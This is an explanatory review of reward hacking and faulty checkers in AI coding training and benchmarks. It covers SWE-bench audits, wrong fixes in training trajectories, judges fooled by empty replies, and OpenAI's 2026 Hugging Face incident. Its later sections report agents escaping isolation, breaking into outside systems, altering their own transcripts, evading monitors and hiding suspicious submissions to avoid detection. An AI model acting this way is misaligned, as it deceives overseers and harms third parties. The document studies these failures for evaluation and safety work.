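Researchers ran into false passes well before language models could write patches. GenProg tried to repair C programs by deleting code and copying in code from elsewhere in the program until all the tests passed. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. When Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), they found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs.

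Some tests checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally means no error occurred, and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Many tests also covered too little of what the programs were supposed to do. Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced the right output on every test input, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning from a function early. Some of these deletions removed useful features or opened security holes.

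Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two. When they reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using better tests that ruled out the incorrect patches, it found no patches, probably because few of the correct fixes were among the edits it could make.

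In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, ran GenProg on hundreds of faulty programs from an introductory programming course. The instructor had written one set of tests for each assignment, and the researchers generated a second set from a correct solution. The median GenProg patch passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the generated ones. Patches did worse on the generated tests when GenProg was given fewer of the instructor's tests. The students also overfitted to the instructor's tests when they fixed their own programs.

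This fits the prediction that optimising hard against one set of tests hurts results on another. But GenProg searched for each patch from scratch, without learning from earlier bugs.

### Attacks on SWE-bench Verified

In an audit first published in June 2026 and revised that November, Rajan measured how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have a test suite that a wrong patch can pass. For each task, an attacking model received the issue, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the fix it must not submit. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

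Rajan discarded passing patches whose text matched the gold patch apart from trivial differences. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which inputs the issue described. The script ran twice with the gold patch, so that Rajan could drop inputs with unstable results, and once with each candidate. These are the shares of 49 tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour:

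| Attacking model | Different on any input | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. All the tasks came from two projects, Django and Astropy.

Some of the patches were blatant cheats, including one that behaved correctly only when it detected that either of two particular tests was calling it. Others were borderline, such as a patch that handled an empty list, as the issue asked, but not the other kinds of empty collection that the gold patch covers. The rate for Sonnet 4 was 16.3%, counting only the patches that a person had read and considered hacks.

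The comparison with the gold patch also kept the audit from counting correct patches as false passes. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched it. When a bug is small, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have memorised some of these fixes.

These rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. A model that is told to cheat and can read the tests will find weaknesses that an agent doing ordinary work would miss. But an agent in training makes many more attempts, and may find weaknesses that the attacker missed in three tries per task.

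Weak tests could also inflate benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions, success was 28.6 points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap seems to arise because some tasks are easier to pass, whether honestly or by hacking. When Rajan pooled three attacks and compared the hacked tasks with others that were about as easy to pass, only a modest difference remained.

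### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also examined patches that had already earned a place in a training set. The developers of SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks, had released 5,016 trajectories used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 patches that weren't identical to the gold patch with the gold patch itself:

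| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The drop from 19.4% to 6.9% comes from Claude Opus 5.5's review of the 169 patches. It classified 91 of the differences as harmless (for example, the patch returned the same items in another order) and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

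No person labelled any of these cases. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first model had judged wrong and added 32 more, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. Both reviewers and the model that wrote the test inputs are Claude models, so they may share blind spots. The reviewers didn't check the 361 patches that differed only on inputs the issue doesn't mention, and some of those patches may have broken other features.

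A few of the wrong fixes would be hard to write by accident. One checked for the random number generator state that the tests used and returned answers from a table. Another made an exception for the exact position that the test checked in a nested data structure. Others did the job badly, such as one that stopped a login service from requiring a secure connection.

Rajan later checked the rest of the trajectories and raised the number of wrong fixes to 324, or 6.5% of the 5,016. In similar audits, 5.4% of the checked patches in the R2E-Gym training set were judged wrong, as were 2.3% of those in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. For two tasks in the Nvidia set, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the original programmers had made at the same time, so an agent could ignore the issue and still pass.

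An audit's result can depend heavily on how it defines a wrong patch. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from high-scoring models, or 0.9%. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews all judged it wrong. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. It writes new tests for requirements that a patch may have missed, and keeps those that the gold patch passes. The audits also covered different models and attempts. The true rate is probably between the two, because Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound, and a new test can be too strict even if the gold patch passes it.

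### Repairing the tests

The obvious response to a false pass is to add a test that catches it. For the invoice script that confuses unpaid with overdue, the new test should fail on that script and pass on the colleague's.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed with the gold patch. In six closely examined failures of this kind from another run, each new test had an ordinary bug. One test passed the same argument to a function twice, which causes an error in Python. Another expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Adding tests like these to a training set would make the tasks impossible to pass honestly, and agents cheat most on such tasks.

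A model's opinion that a test works is a poor substitute for running the test. In 92 cases, a judge model concluded that a new test would block its target patch. Running the tests settled 61 of these cases and showed that the judge was wrong in 30. In 14 of those, the test failed with the gold patch, and in the other 16 it passed with both the gold patch and the target patch, so it did not block the target. In one run, the judge considered seven of eight tasks repaired, but Rajan could confirm only one.

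Later repairs worked much better because Rajan kept only tests that passed with the gold patch and failed with the wrong patch. This produced usable tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith trajectories.

A test that blocks one wrong patch may still let others through. Maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a software benchmark, but Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of 100 tasks sampled from those that remained. It hacked only two of 62 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

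### Tests that reject correct patches

An auditor looks for false fails by starting with attempts that the tests rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details that the issue didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the issue didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

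In its summary, OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. The detailed results also include flaws in the task descriptions, so the share with faulty tests may be a little lower.

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another task, the tests cover all three bugs that the original patch fixed, but the agent is given a description of only one.

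The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500, and there may be others among the tasks it didn't audit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible.

Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the gold patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If a test suite accepts only the original programmer's choices, execution feedback rewards similarity to the gold patch, much as a direct comparison with the patch would.

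OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34.1%. Many of the flagged tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, which cause false fails. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which allows false passes.

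The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests, memorised patches and lucky guesses about the hidden requirements could each explain some of these passes.

### Wrong keys and rejected answers

An answer key can be wrong. If the accountant writes down 18 instead of 17, a correct count fails and a script that counts one invoice too many passes. If the wrong answer is long and specific, an agent is unlikely to produce it by accident, so every attempt gets 0 and the task is wasted, unless the agent has memorised the key.

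In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) came across three wrong answer keys in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They were studying the program that compares a model's answer with the key, and that program made far more mistakes. Because they weren't searching for wrong keys, their count is little evidence of how common such keys are.

A small reasoning model attempted each problem four times. The comparison program, Prime Verifier, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then checked these rejected answers, and both marked about 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. Of the more than one million attempts, fewer than 9% were correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected.

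Answers containing ordinary words caused the most trouble. The program also rejected some answers for their spacing or notation, for example when the answer used an interval and the key used an inequality.

During GRPO training on difficult questions, about 20% of attempts were correct but marked wrong. At the start of training, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of the questions, while the language models checking the attempts found none for only 35%. GRPO therefore got no training signal from many questions that the model being trained could sometimes answer.

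Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. Using it during training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of questions with hard-to-match answers from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on three ordinary mathematics benchmarks changed by between −1.2 and 1.0 points. The training questions had been chosen because they produced false fails, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a typical training set.

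Numerical checkers can also be too lenient. Rajan deliberately corrupted correct outputs for 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing, for example by scaling or shuffling the numbers. Five of the 40 checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the best results were missing. Corrupting correct outputs can reveal flaws that an attack misses. An agent that spent up to an hour on each task trying to fool the checkers, without reading them, never succeeded on the 61 tasks it finished.

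### Judges that accept empty answers

A language-model grader can match "17 overdue" to "17", so it avoids many false fails, but it can also accept replies that contain no answer. TinyV rechecks only rejected answers, so any rejection it wrongly overturns becomes a false pass.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The model had started replying with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded these replies even though it was given the correct answer each time.

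They then tested ten empty replies on several judges, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in four languages. On one set of factual and common-sense questions, the judges accepted the empty replies this often:

| Judge | Average over ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
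| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the most successful reply was "Let's solve this problem step by step." If this judge accepts a model's honest attempts less than 70% of the time, the model can earn more reward by writing only that sentence. Even a low acceptance rate for such a reply could matter on hard questions, where honest attempts rarely succeed.

Asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably solve the problem, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 that contained only a solution's opening sentence and were labelled wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the empty replies on any of the five benchmarks, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

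All the judges in this audit date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest were already much harder to fool. The results are most relevant to developers who use a cheaper judge because training requires so many verdicts.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

Even a patch that solves the issue may be too messy for a project to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to decide. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a project.)

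The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had once accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results, so that an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

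Some of the rejected patches were false passes that didn't solve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A reward based only on tests doesn't discourage these faults of style, since a messy patch that passes scores the same as a clean one.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Unlike most human contributors, the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

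Maintainers rarely accepted patches that the tests had failed. They reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR did not. With only 27 issues, the true share of issues where the tests rejected a valid patch could also be as high as about 19%.

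### How much an error rate matters in training

An audit can show how often a checker is wrong, but the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much those errors harm a model trained with the checker. In the MBPP experiment on leaky tests, false passes had almost no effect on training. In Countdown-Code, a much smaller share of cheats in the copied examples was enough to start widespread cheating in some models.

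An audit that only counts wrong patches gives a one-off bug the same weight as a cheat that earns reward on many tasks, as rewriting the test file did in Countdown-Code. The cheat matters more, so the audit would be more useful to developers if it also recorded on how many tasks each kind of error could earn reward.

Training also changes which errors matter. An auditor who checked Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts only on ordinary solutions might find few mistakes and miss that it can accept a reply containing only the word "Solution". Once a model in training discovers that reply, the judge's error rate on its attempts can rise sharply. Shum and colleagues had a similar problem with two learned judges. Both looked equally good at picking the best attempt, but one caused training to collapse.

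Rajan makes no claim about how the wrong fixes in 324 training trajectories affected SWE-agent-LM-32B. The only direct way to measure the harm is to train the model again without those trajectories and compare it with a version trained without 324 correct ones instead.

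## Records from training runs and released models

Developers and outside evaluators sometimes catch models cheating in real training runs and tests. Their records cover larger models and more varied tasks than most controlled experiments, but it is usually harder to tell what caused the cheating. The most detailed record concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

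### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models can exploit security flaws in software. In each task, the agent must break into a program and retrieve a *flag*, a secret string that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but its technical report of August 2026 describes how they got around both restrictions. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

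METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with researchers from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

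In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any of their tasks without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended security flaw, too.

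OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had a flag that would have passed, and that the break-in did not raise their scores.

The answer signal failed here because the scorer compared the agent's string with a known correct one, and a match did not prove that the agent had broken into the program. A flag is practically impossible to guess, but an agent may still be able to work it out or look it up without breaking in.

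Checking the agent's method as well would close this gap, but it would also give agents a reason to falsify the record of what they did. These agents expected such a check and looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

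### What earned reward in earlier training

The agents were taking a test, so their scores did not train them. To find out where the behaviour came from, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past attempts, including attempts from the training runs that produced these models.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in this setup, obtained the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In its reasoning, it had wondered whether this was allowed and decided, "We just need solve. Fine."

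This case mixed the two signals. The feedback came from running programs, but the expected outputs came from a known correct program, as in the invoice tests made with the colleague's script. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because an exact copy passes every test the original passes. The developer would have to keep the original out of reach or check where the submitted code came from.

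Another agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a reward. The check was accurate, since the post did show the required time, but the execution signal failed because the reward depended on the final state of the environment. A further check for unexpected changes elsewhere on the machine might have caught the problem.

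Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was simpler. Agents usually looked up answers on public websites or in *version history*, the record of past changes to a program's code. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these cases involved each signal, but tests of finished models include an example of each. Evaluators at the US standards agency NIST caught agents searching the web for walkthroughs of Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions, and copying the flags, which is a failure of the answer signal. NIST also describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that searched the version history for information about later versions of the code. If an agent finds the gold patch there and submits it, the tests will pass, so this is a failure of the execution signal even though the agent copied a known answer.

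Lookups can affect scores. NIST cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that models did about 15% worse on some benchmarks when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks. The line between acceptable and unacceptable lookups is not always clear, though. OpenAI notes that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, and a programmer who checks whether someone has already fixed a bug is doing the job well.

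Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. So did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, which OpenAI measured over part of one run. Rewards may have reinforced the behaviour, as they did in Countdown-Code, but the increases could also have occurred because the tasks became harder during the run or the intended tools failed more often. OpenAI says only that reinforcement of this behaviour "may have contributed" to the research model's later actions.

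Agents also communicated without permission during training. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began in tasks where agents were supposed to work together and then spread to tasks where they weren't. If so, the original rewards were for legitimate teamwork, and a better checker on those tasks would not have prevented the problem.

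### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

At least some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's builders included some impossible tasks by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a security flaw is exploitable. Impossible tasks also occur in training. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's training tasks required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach, and the agent tried to break through the restriction.

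These records are consistent with the experiments on impossible tasks, where agents cheated far more than on solvable ones, and with the theory, in which a lone successful cheat on an impossible task gets the highest score GRPO can give. But the 47-fold difference also reflects how long the agents worked. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked, and an agent that solves its task quickly stops before it has much chance to find the board.

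*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test in which a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey of recent evidence, suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

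As a remedy, OpenAI plans to use more graders that consider how an agent completed a task, and to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at an impossible task, six report the problem, one cheats without detection and one simply fails. If only the cheat earns reward, GRPO gives it a score of 2.65. If an honest report earns as much as a success, the failure scores −2.65 and the cheat and the six reports each score 0.38, so the cheat still gains a little.

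A grader would need reliable information about which tasks are broken and which are hard but solvable, and even ExploitGym's builders didn't have this for their tasks. If the grader also rewards agents for giving up on solvable tasks, they may stop trying, much like the models in *KARL* that learned to abstain too often.

Changing the harness may reduce attacks on outside systems without any training. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model makes such attacks while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public ChatGPT product. The same weights can therefore produce very different records, depending on the instructions and tools around them.

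### How cheating affected the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated:

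| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

To see how the estimates can differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would extend to tasks of this length only if cheating counts as success, because the other two rates are below 50%.

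METR normally counts cheats as failures, but this may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

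METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, which would undermine an execution signal. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which would undermine an answer signal. METR adds that the prompt and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

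METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and OpenAI had shared its findings. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### Whether newer models cheat less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, not only cheating.

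A drop in flags may mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. In the same overview, OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra then gets half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. There is no evidence that this happened in the simulation. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, and Astra also did better than Sol in other tests of whether it respected security limits.

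Sceptics have also pointed out that the improvement was uneven. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which the model could take a second flag planted outside the task. Sol went for this flag in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. In the Codex simulation, however, the two models were flagged for minor misbehaviour almost the same number of times. This might mean that OpenAI's training targeted the failures the company already knew about. In the planted-flag test, Astra often reasoned about how it would be graded, so it may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

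The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a reader's objection that a low rate of cheating isn't the same as alignment. An OpenAI employee agreed but said Astra was still more aligned than Sol "in some real sense". The commentary similarly concludes that Astra seems better than Sol in important ways, but that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

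Tests by outsiders help because they use the same tasks for models from different companies. The safety testing firm Gray Swan began publishing such results in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model several times in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, and averages the 25 results. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

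| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences between models are probably real, but the small ones may not be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain. An average also doesn't show how much cheating varies across scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat in nearly every run of some scenarios and never in others, or about 60% of the time in all of them.

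In the published comparisons, newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% also looks like a large improvement on the behaviour METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR used different tasks and a different definition of cheating.

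Gray Swan's definition is broad. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. A checker that measured only free space would have rewarded the deletion, which would be a failure of the execution signal. But the agent may have been careless rather than trying to fool anyone. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

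### Measuring how often released models guess

Right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, so released models may guess often. An evaluator can measure this by taking the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

A model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. If one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest, it is wrong on 10% of all questions. A model that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on only a fifth of the rest is wrong on 12%. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it is a better measure of guessing than of accuracy.

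It is still poor evidence about the effect of any particular training signal. Released models differ in size, training data, instructions and rewards, and developers don't publish enough about the rewards to compare them. One company may have penalised wrong answers while another trained its model on examples of abstaining. Some wrong answers may also have arisen before any reward training, as Kalai and colleagues showed.

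If the same models guess and cheat often, right-or-wrong rewards might be the main cause of both problems, but other causes, such as less careful training in general, could also explain the pattern. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to train copies of one model with rewards that differ only in how they score wrong answers and abstentions, as in the *TruthRL* experiments.

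### The limits of these records

Most of what the public knows about cheating during training comes from the companies doing the training, and they choose what to disclose. OpenAI published an unusual amount about the July incident, but did so after Hugging Face announced the break-in. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover earlier events in training, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The findings about the copied library, the altered post and the rise in cheating therefore rest on OpenAI's account.

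OpenAI had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the evaluation's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Reports from users have a different bias, because users can't report a cheat they never noticed. They are probably more likely to notice a deleted folder than a patch that passes its tests for the wrong reason. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild had collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, according to its page *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. The 6.0% isn't a rate of cheating, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. The project also hasn't verified the reports.

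Developers also report cheating in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model made a scoring system always return perfect scores. In two others, it knowingly used unfair methods, such as gaining access to the correct data. Cheats of the first kind could defeat either signal, because they change the score. Access to the correct data defeats the answer signal. These few examples show that such cheating is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens.

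A cheating rate measured on one form of a model may not apply to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in areas such as cybersecurity, and it can't cheat on a task that a safeguard stops it from attempting.

Cheating is also hard to detect. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, but the institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In one case from the Mythos Preview card, the model had a nearly perfect submission that was obviously the product of cheating.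 It submitted a less suspicious one, and its reasoning referred to avoiding detection.

Because detection is imperfect, the recorded rate can change when either the model or the monitor changes. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. That is plausible, but the models it compared differed in many ways besides their training methods.

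The records also have no control group. In the July incident, many of the agents had impossible tasks, long running times and a message board full of other agents' ideas for cheating. Any of these could have made them more likely to join the attack. Vaid tested the influence of other agents separately by varying what each agent saw. In his networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents on the real message board may well have influenced each other in a similar way, but they had found the board themselves, often because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

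METR wants investigators tracing such causes to have the access they need to search training data for similar incidents and count how often they occurred, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For more thorough investigations, METR recommends removing parts of the training data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For the research model, that could mean repeating part of its training without the impossible tasks, and repeating it again without the tasks that taught agents to work together.
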